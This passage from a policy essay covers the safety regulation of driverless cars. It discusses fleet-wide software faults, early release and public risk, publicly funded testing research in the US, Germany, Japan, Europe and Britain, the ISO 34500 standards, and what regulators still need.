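Moreover, the SHRP 2 data come from human drivers, and researchers found the crashes and near-crashes by first searching for signs such as harsh braking and swerving. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian will not brake or swerve to avoid them, so it may pass close to several people without leaving any such sign in its own data.

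Neither indicator would have revealed the school bus problem, since a car can pass a bus slowly and at a comfortable distance. To detect such problems, authorities need reports of traffic violations. Under California's new rules, police can issue a notice when a driverless car commits a violation, and the company has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 in serious cases, according to Particle News. But police see only a few of the violations. The school district in Austin counted so many because it had cameras on its buses.

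### When every car has the same fault

Suppose one human driver in a hundred freezes at a dark traffic signal. Among 3,000 drivers, about 30 will freeze, and traffic will move around them. Now suppose 3,000 driverless cars run the same software, which has a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes every car freeze. The expected number of frozen cars is again 30, but the actual number is either zero or 3,000. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, even though only the second can block a city.

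Shared software also has an advantage, because a company can correct every car within days. The harm a fault does depends on how far the fleet drives before someone stops it. The table is based on hypothetical cars that drive day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour and have a fault that makes them twice as likely as human drivers to have an injury crash.

| Fleet | Miles driven in five days | Extra injury crashes |
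|---|---|---|
| 100 cars | 300,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 cars | 3 million | 11 |
| 10,000 cars | 30 million | 113 |

The five-day American reporting deadline suits a small fleet, but a large one can do a lot of damage before the first report is due. A better rule would shorten the deadline as the fleet grows. Companies can also send an update to a few cars first, which would expose a drastic fault but not a moderate one. If 5% of Waymo's fleet drove about 200,000 miles in a week, an update that doubled those cars' rate of injury crashes would add only about 0.13 crashes that week.

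In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that the UN rules should require an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, and should divide responsibility more clearly between manufacturers and the companies that operate the vehicles. Britain asked how a system should behave when it expects remote support and does not get it. GlobalAutoRegs lists these issues among the candidates for the next phase of work, so none of them is covered by the rules that governments approved in June.

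A useful plan would have to specify who can stop the fleet and how quickly. It would also have to cover what happens next, because a stop order can itself cause harm if hundreds of cars stop on bridges and in front of fire stations. The plan would need to include how many people are available to move the cars, and whether they can reach the cars in a blocked city. A regulator could test the plan with a drill, which is much easier than testing every event that might trigger it.

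### Who bears the risk

Critics of early release say it turns the public into test subjects. In a medical trial, patients agree to take part, an independent committee reviews the plan, and researchers can set rules in advance for stopping the trial. A pedestrian in San Francisco has not agreed to take part in a test of driverless taxis and may never ride in one.

Defenders of early release usually reply that delay also leads to deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made this case in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) by comparing the release of automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives under most of their assumptions, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. Defenders can also point out that pedestrians already share the road with newly licensed teenagers without having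 agreed to it.

Both arguments have merit, but the reply depends on knowing that the cars are safer. By RAND's own figures, it could take 11 billion miles of driving to show that a fleet's death rate is 20% below the human rate, and far more to show a 10% improvement. When a company first removes the safety driver, officials do not know whether a delay would cause more deaths or prevent them. The comparison with teenagers is also incomplete, because a new driver's bad habits affect only one car, not a whole fleet.

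A small first release is the best way to handle this uncertainty. Suppose a new system is three times as likely as a human driver to have an injury crash. Over 2 million miles it would cause about 23 injury crashes, about 15 more than human drivers would, and the problem would be obvious. Over 200 million miles it would cause about 1,500 more than human drivers would. A fleet of 100 cars can drive the 2 million miles in about five weeks. If the system turns out to be as safe as Waymo's, a larger fleet driving 200 million miles a year could have prevented about 60 injury crashes in those five weeks.

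People on the road still bear the risk of those first 2 million miles without having agreed to it. Officials can give them some of the protection that patients have by publishing the results and deciding beforehand what would end the trial. The harm from delay also depends on what a regulator delays. Keeping Waymo out of San Francisco would now probably lead to more injuries, since its cars have far fewer injury crashes there than human drivers do. Keeping its cars off the freeways while they learn to handle roadworks does much less harm, because passengers can still take slower streets.

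## Public funding of testing research

Other companies' self-driving cars will also meet roadworks on freeways. If Waymo published its recordings from Highway 101, those companies could test for the same layouts before sending their own cars there. But Waymo paid to collect the recordings, and its rivals would get them free. Supporters of public funding see this as a reason for governments to pay for test methods and scenario data.

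### The case for public money

The argument for public funding starts from the claim that scenario data and test methods help every company, and that one company can use them without reducing what is available to others. Suppose ten companies each drive 10 million miles, and a certain hazard appears on average once every 50 million miles. Each company has only an 18% chance of encountering it. If they share what they find, there is an 86% chance that all ten will know about it.

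The case for public funding is most convincing for research into types of scenario, since a hazard such as a loose trailer can endanger any car. Knowing the exact distance and light at which one company's detector misses the trailer may be of little use to a company with different cameras and software.

The case for public funding also rests on the assumption that companies will not share enough by themselves. Recordings are expensive, and a list of near-misses could expose a company's weaknesses to competitors and lawyers. EARPA, an association of European automotive researchers, says in *Project Safety assurance framework for connected, automated mobility systems* that separate efforts to develop test methods are leading to "silo solutions". However, Japan's carmakers publish a joint evaluation framework, and German competitors worked together in PEGASUS. Companies seem more willing to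 agree on methods than to share recordings.

An authority that cannot judge a manufacturer's evidence has to trust the manufacturer. In its 2018 report for the British government, the Transport Systems Catapult listed access to suitable assessment tools among regulators' needs. It also found comparatively few people working on simulation to verify autonomous vehicles, many of them "hidden" in large organisations. Without such people, an authority will struggle to question a simulation handbook. Research grants solve this only if the authority can use the results or hire some of the researchers. If a carmaker hires them all, the authority will be even less able to judge the evidence it receives.

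Even if all these claims are true, governments could require companies to share data instead of funding research themselves. The case for public money is strongest for work that companies have reason to avoid, such as developing a rule for when to stop testing, which might require them to test for longer.

### American programmes

NIST develops free tools that measure which combinations of conditions a set of tests has covered. The usual coverage check for critical aircraft software typically takes 85% to 90% or more of the development budget, according to a NASA study that NIST cites, and it does not work for neural networks. Some researchers instead measure "neuron coverage", roughly the share of a network's artificial neurons that the tests activate, but NIST doubts that this measure is very useful for judging safety. In 2020 Gladisch and colleagues showed that combination coverage can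 also identify kinds of images missing from a dataset. Neither the EU regulation nor the UN rules require a particular level of combination coverage.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) planned to spend $20 million over two years on research into the safety of systems that learn. Its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered up to $1.5 million per project. Open Philanthropy, a private funder, recommended a $5 million grant towards the programme. NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, only some of which concern vehicles. One, at the University of Virginia, generates rare but realistic scenarios that make driving software fail, then improves the software to prevent the same failures.

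NSF said the programme would succeed if developers could explain informally why their systems were safe in unpredictable environments and support the explanation with rigorous evidence. This is close to what a safety case requires, but NSF's criterion did not include whether an authority could check the explanation and evidence. The last deadline for proposals was in January 2024, and grants could run for up to four years, so some projects may still be under way.

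DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched the Assured Autonomy program in August 2017. DARPA's budget document, *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), lists $15.7 million for the program in 2018, $17.5 million in 2019 and a request for $25.6 million for 2020. The program aimed for "continual assurance", in which developers make a provisional case for safety before release and the system keeps checking that case during use. For example, a monitor could warn that the camera images no longer resemble the training data, so the test results may no longer apply.

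DARPA promised publicly available tools for commercial and military developers, according to its *Assured Autonomy*. The Pentagon's office for operational testing featured the programme on its website in May 2022 (DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy*), so the testers knew about it, but this does not show that they used the tools.

### Germany's shared formats

PEGASUS, the €34.5 million project on motorway driving, led to VVM, a project on city junctions. VVM had a budget of €47 million and was planned to run for four years from July 2019, according to slides published by SIP-adus, a Japanese government programme.

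The most lasting result of PEGASUS may be its contribution to common file formats. ASAM (2021), an industry standards body, reports that the project fostered a common understanding of OpenDRIVE, which describes roads, and OpenSCENARIO, which describes what road users do on them. If a manufacturer supplies its cyclist scenario in these formats, an authority can run the same scenario in a different simulator and see whether the result changes. The formats do not determine how much evidence is enough.

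According to Fraunhofer IESE's *Joint project on verification and validation methods completed*, VVM's partners offered their results as a new development standard. Such a proposal has no legal force until a standards body or an authority adopts it.

### Japan and the ISO 34500 series

Japan has the clearest example of public funding that influenced a standard. In September 2018, a working group at ISO, the international standards body, began five projects on testing automated driving. Japan led the project on a safety evaluation framework, using results from SAKURA, a research project funded by METI, its industry ministry. ISO published the framework as ISO 34502 in November 2022.

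METI's *New International Standard Issued for the Scenario-Based Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022) describes the evaluation procedure. The developer sets a safety target, such as doing better than a competent driver, and chooses the ranges of speed and distance to test. The developer then identifies critical scenarios within those ranges, runs them and compares the results with the target. If the system misses the target, the developer revises the system and starts again.

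ISO 34502, *Scenario based safety evaluation framework* (2022), covers only limited-access highways. The working group's remit also excludes requirements for what a driving function must do, according to DIVP (2024), another METI-funded project. A developer can therefore follow ISO 34502 exactly and still choose a target that an authority would reject.

ISO 34502 belongs to a growing series:

| Standard | Subject | Published |
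|---|---|---|
| ISO 34501 | Vocabulary | 2022 |
| ISO 34502 | Framework for safety evaluation | 2022 |
| ISO 34503 | How to specify an operational design domain | 2023 |
| ISO 34504 | How to categorise scenarios | 2024 |
| ISO 34505 | How to evaluate scenarios and turn them into test cases | 2025 |
| ISO 34508 | Types of driving behaviour | Work began in February 2026 |

ISO 34505, *Scenario evaluation and test case generation* (2025), comes closest to addressing the problems of choosing tests and deciding what they prove. It includes ways to rank scenarios, check the validity of a simulation and assess how often a scenario occurs.

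Japanese research has probably affected a binding rule too. *ADS Safety Assurance Initiative in Japan* (Inoue, 2024) lists a model of a competent and careful driver among SAKURA's achievements. UN Regulation No. 157, a 2020 rule on automated lane keeping, includes guidance based on such a model, which Japan proposed. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger from a cut-in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. An authority can use those figures to work out which collisions a system should avoid. The newer UN rules on driverless systems give no equivalent figures.

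Since 2023 METI has run SAKURA alongside DIVP, which simulates sensors, and AD-URBAN, which studies how vehicles recognise objects. In one DIVP experiment, the software recognised traffic lights on real roads about 98% of the time in normal weather and in light rain. In simulated heavy rain, the rate fell to 87%. Simulation is useful here because researchers cannot control when heavy rain falls on a public road, but that also leaves them with little real evidence to check the 87% against.

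Inoue also describes simulations for a planned automated bus service. In one, a bicycle came out from behind a street tree, and the camera did not recognise it until it was very close to the bus. In another test, a camera high on the bus helped detect children early, but the software sometimes confused them with roadside poles. Inoue's group planned to include such findings in the documents for approving regional services. Of all these programmes, this one comes closest to supplying evidence for an actual approval.

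JARI (2024), the research institute that runs SAKURA, said it was extending the method from highways to ordinary roads. In *Japanese safety assurance activity*, Kitajima (2024) expected SAKURA's scenario database to be complete by the end of the 2025 financial year, in March 2026. That month NEDO (2026), a public research funder, published a proposal for a draft method of safety evaluation.

### Scenario databases in Europe and Britain

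A scenario database can serve the public as a crash database does, as long as someone keeps it up to date. It also needs to record how many miles of driving its recordings came from. If a database holds 400 recordings of loose trailers, a tester can reproduce them but cannot work out the risk. If the tester also knows that the recordings came from 40 million miles of driving, they can calculate a rate of one per 100,000 miles.

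The EU's SUNRISE project tried to connect existing scenario databases instead of building a new one. It ran from September 2022 to August 2025 with a budget of €13.5 million, according to ERTICO, a European partnership on transport technology. Users of SUNRISE's system can search several databases at once and send each scenario to a simulator or a test track. CORDIS, the EU's research database, also lists a method for selecting scenarios and a modular set of simulation tools for the project. Connecting databases lets each owner keep control of its data, but a search can only find what the owners have agreed to include.

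SUNRISE designed its framework to fit the approach the UN had already adopted, so the project did more to help companies follow the rules than to change them. A later EU project, SYNERGIES, was due to use SUNRISE's online handbook, according to Connected Automated Driving's *An interactive tool for CCAM safety validation*.

In Britain, the Transport Systems Catapult considered whether companies that used a public testing system should have to share data. This requirement would discourage companies from taking data without contributing any, but they could still share only their least revealing recordings. The University of Warwick and the American company Deepen AI launched a shared scenario database called Safety Pool in 2021. British work also influenced the ISO series. The government sponsored PAS 1883, a 2020 specification for describing operational design domains, and ISO 34503 later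 covered the same subject internationally. Siddartha Khastgir of Warwick had a leading role in both.

| Programme | Position in late 2026 | Effect on standards or rules |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's coverage tools | NIST still maintains them | No requirement in EU or UN vehicle rules |
| NSF's safety programme | Closed to new proposals | None known |
| DARPA's Assured Autonomy | Research over | None known |
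| PEGASUS and VVM | Ended in 2019 and 2023 | Helped to establish shared file formats |
| SAKURA | Database due by March 2026 | Basis for ISO 34502, and probably a driver model in a UN rule |
| SUNRISE | Ended in August 2025 | Followed the UN's approach |
| British work on scenarios and operating domains | Database launched in 2021 | Contributed to ISO 34503 |

Most of these programmes were temporary, which is a problem because authorities will need the tools and data for as long as they approve vehicles. None of the programmes appears to have lost its funding early.

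### Objections to public funding

Companies know far more than public researchers about how their systems fail. Waymo's fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, while NSF's largest grants were $1.5 million for up to four years, so public researchers will rarely find a fault in a company's car before its own engineers do.

This is a good reason not to pay universities to copy what companies already do. It is a weaker objection to funding research on how to judge the results, but researchers do not always choose that subject either. In the literature search by Song and colleagues, only one of the relevant papers was about whether testing was complete. Funders who want research on completeness will have to ask for it specifically.

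Another objection is that public tools go out of date. PEGASUS began with motorway driving in 2016, but companies now run driverless taxis in cities and train single networks to do most of the driving. American tools also depend on yearly budgets. During one lapse in federal funding, NIST posted a notice that most of its website was not being updated. A file format or a method of counting combinations can stay useful through several generations of driving software, but a simulated sensor may need replacing when carmakers change the real one. Funders should set aside money for maintenance before they pay for a simulator or a database.

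The most serious objection is that these projects may serve national manufacturers. METI mentioned the car industry's international competitiveness when it announced ISO 34502, and Fraunhofer IESE said VVM's results would strengthen competitiveness. According to minutes METI published in 2024, the committee that discussed the Japanese projects included the carmakers' association, the parts supplier Denso and Sony's semiconductor company among its members. Officials from the industry and transport ministries also attended.

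Manufacturers have to take part, because a test method that doesn't account for how cars work would be useless. But they could steer a standard towards scenarios that their own cars already handle. ISO's process gives other countries a chance to object, though their delegations may include manufacturers with similar interests. A funder can reduce this risk by publishing the data behind each proposed limit and paying independent researchers to look for scenarios the standard leaves out.

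### Other uses for the same money

SUNRISE's €13.5 million would pay for 30 engineers at an approval authority for three years, if each cost €150,000 a year. The engineers could rerun a manufacturer's simulations, choose difficult track tests and read far more of a safety case than a small visiting team can. Unlike a research consortium, they would also be available to assess the next application.

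The money would buy much less certainty on a test track. At an assumed €5,000 a day and 48 runs a day, it would pay for about 130,000 runs. If testers drew the scenarios at random from real use and the car passed every run, they could say with 95% confidence that this version of the car failed in fewer than one scenario in 43,000. A shared track is more useful for checking simulators and for small companies that cannot afford their own.

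An independent laboratory could test several companies' cars under the same conditions, and small countries could use it instead of each hiring a full team. If manufacturers paid its fees and could choose between laboratories, the laboratory would have an incentive to be lenient. Public funding would reduce that incentive.

Requiring companies to share incident data costs the government the least. NHTSA expects about 5,400 crash reports a year for automated driving systems. At two hours per report, six or seven full-time analysts could read them all.

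Reporting duties and permanent staff should come first, because an authority without them can make little use of better research. But even 30 capable engineers would lack accepted methods for some of the decisions they have to make, and hiring more would not provide those methods.

### What regulators most need to know

Authorities need a stopping rule for scenario-based testing, fixed before the tests begin, that sets how much more testing a company must do after each failure and repair. Researchers could try out possible rules on old test records from systems that are now in service. They would stop reading each record at the point where the rule would have allowed testing to end, then count the serious faults that appeared afterwards. Companies hold most of these records, so a funder or an authority would have to get access to them.

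Authorities also need an estimate of risk based on selected tests. Researchers could best check such an estimate by publishing a predicted rate of injury crashes before a fleet expands, then comparing it with the actual rate. Measuring that rate to within 20% requires about 96 crashes. At Waymo's present rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that is about 143 million miles, or 36 weeks at 4 million miles a week. This check would have been impossible when PEGASUS began. The company would probably update its software during those weeks, so the researchers would also need to predict the effect of each update.

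Research is still needed on how to test a simulator's validity when failures are rare. Researchers could plant known faults in driving software, confirm on a track that each one causes a failure, and check whether the simulator shows the same failure. If the simulator revealed all of 30 randomly chosen faults, they could be 95% confident that it would reveal at least 90% of faults of the same kind. Faults that arise in training may be harder to reproduce than planted ones, so the researchers should include real faults that companies have already repaired. They could also check DIVP's figure of 87% by measuring how well a system recognises traffic lights on a track with artificial rain.
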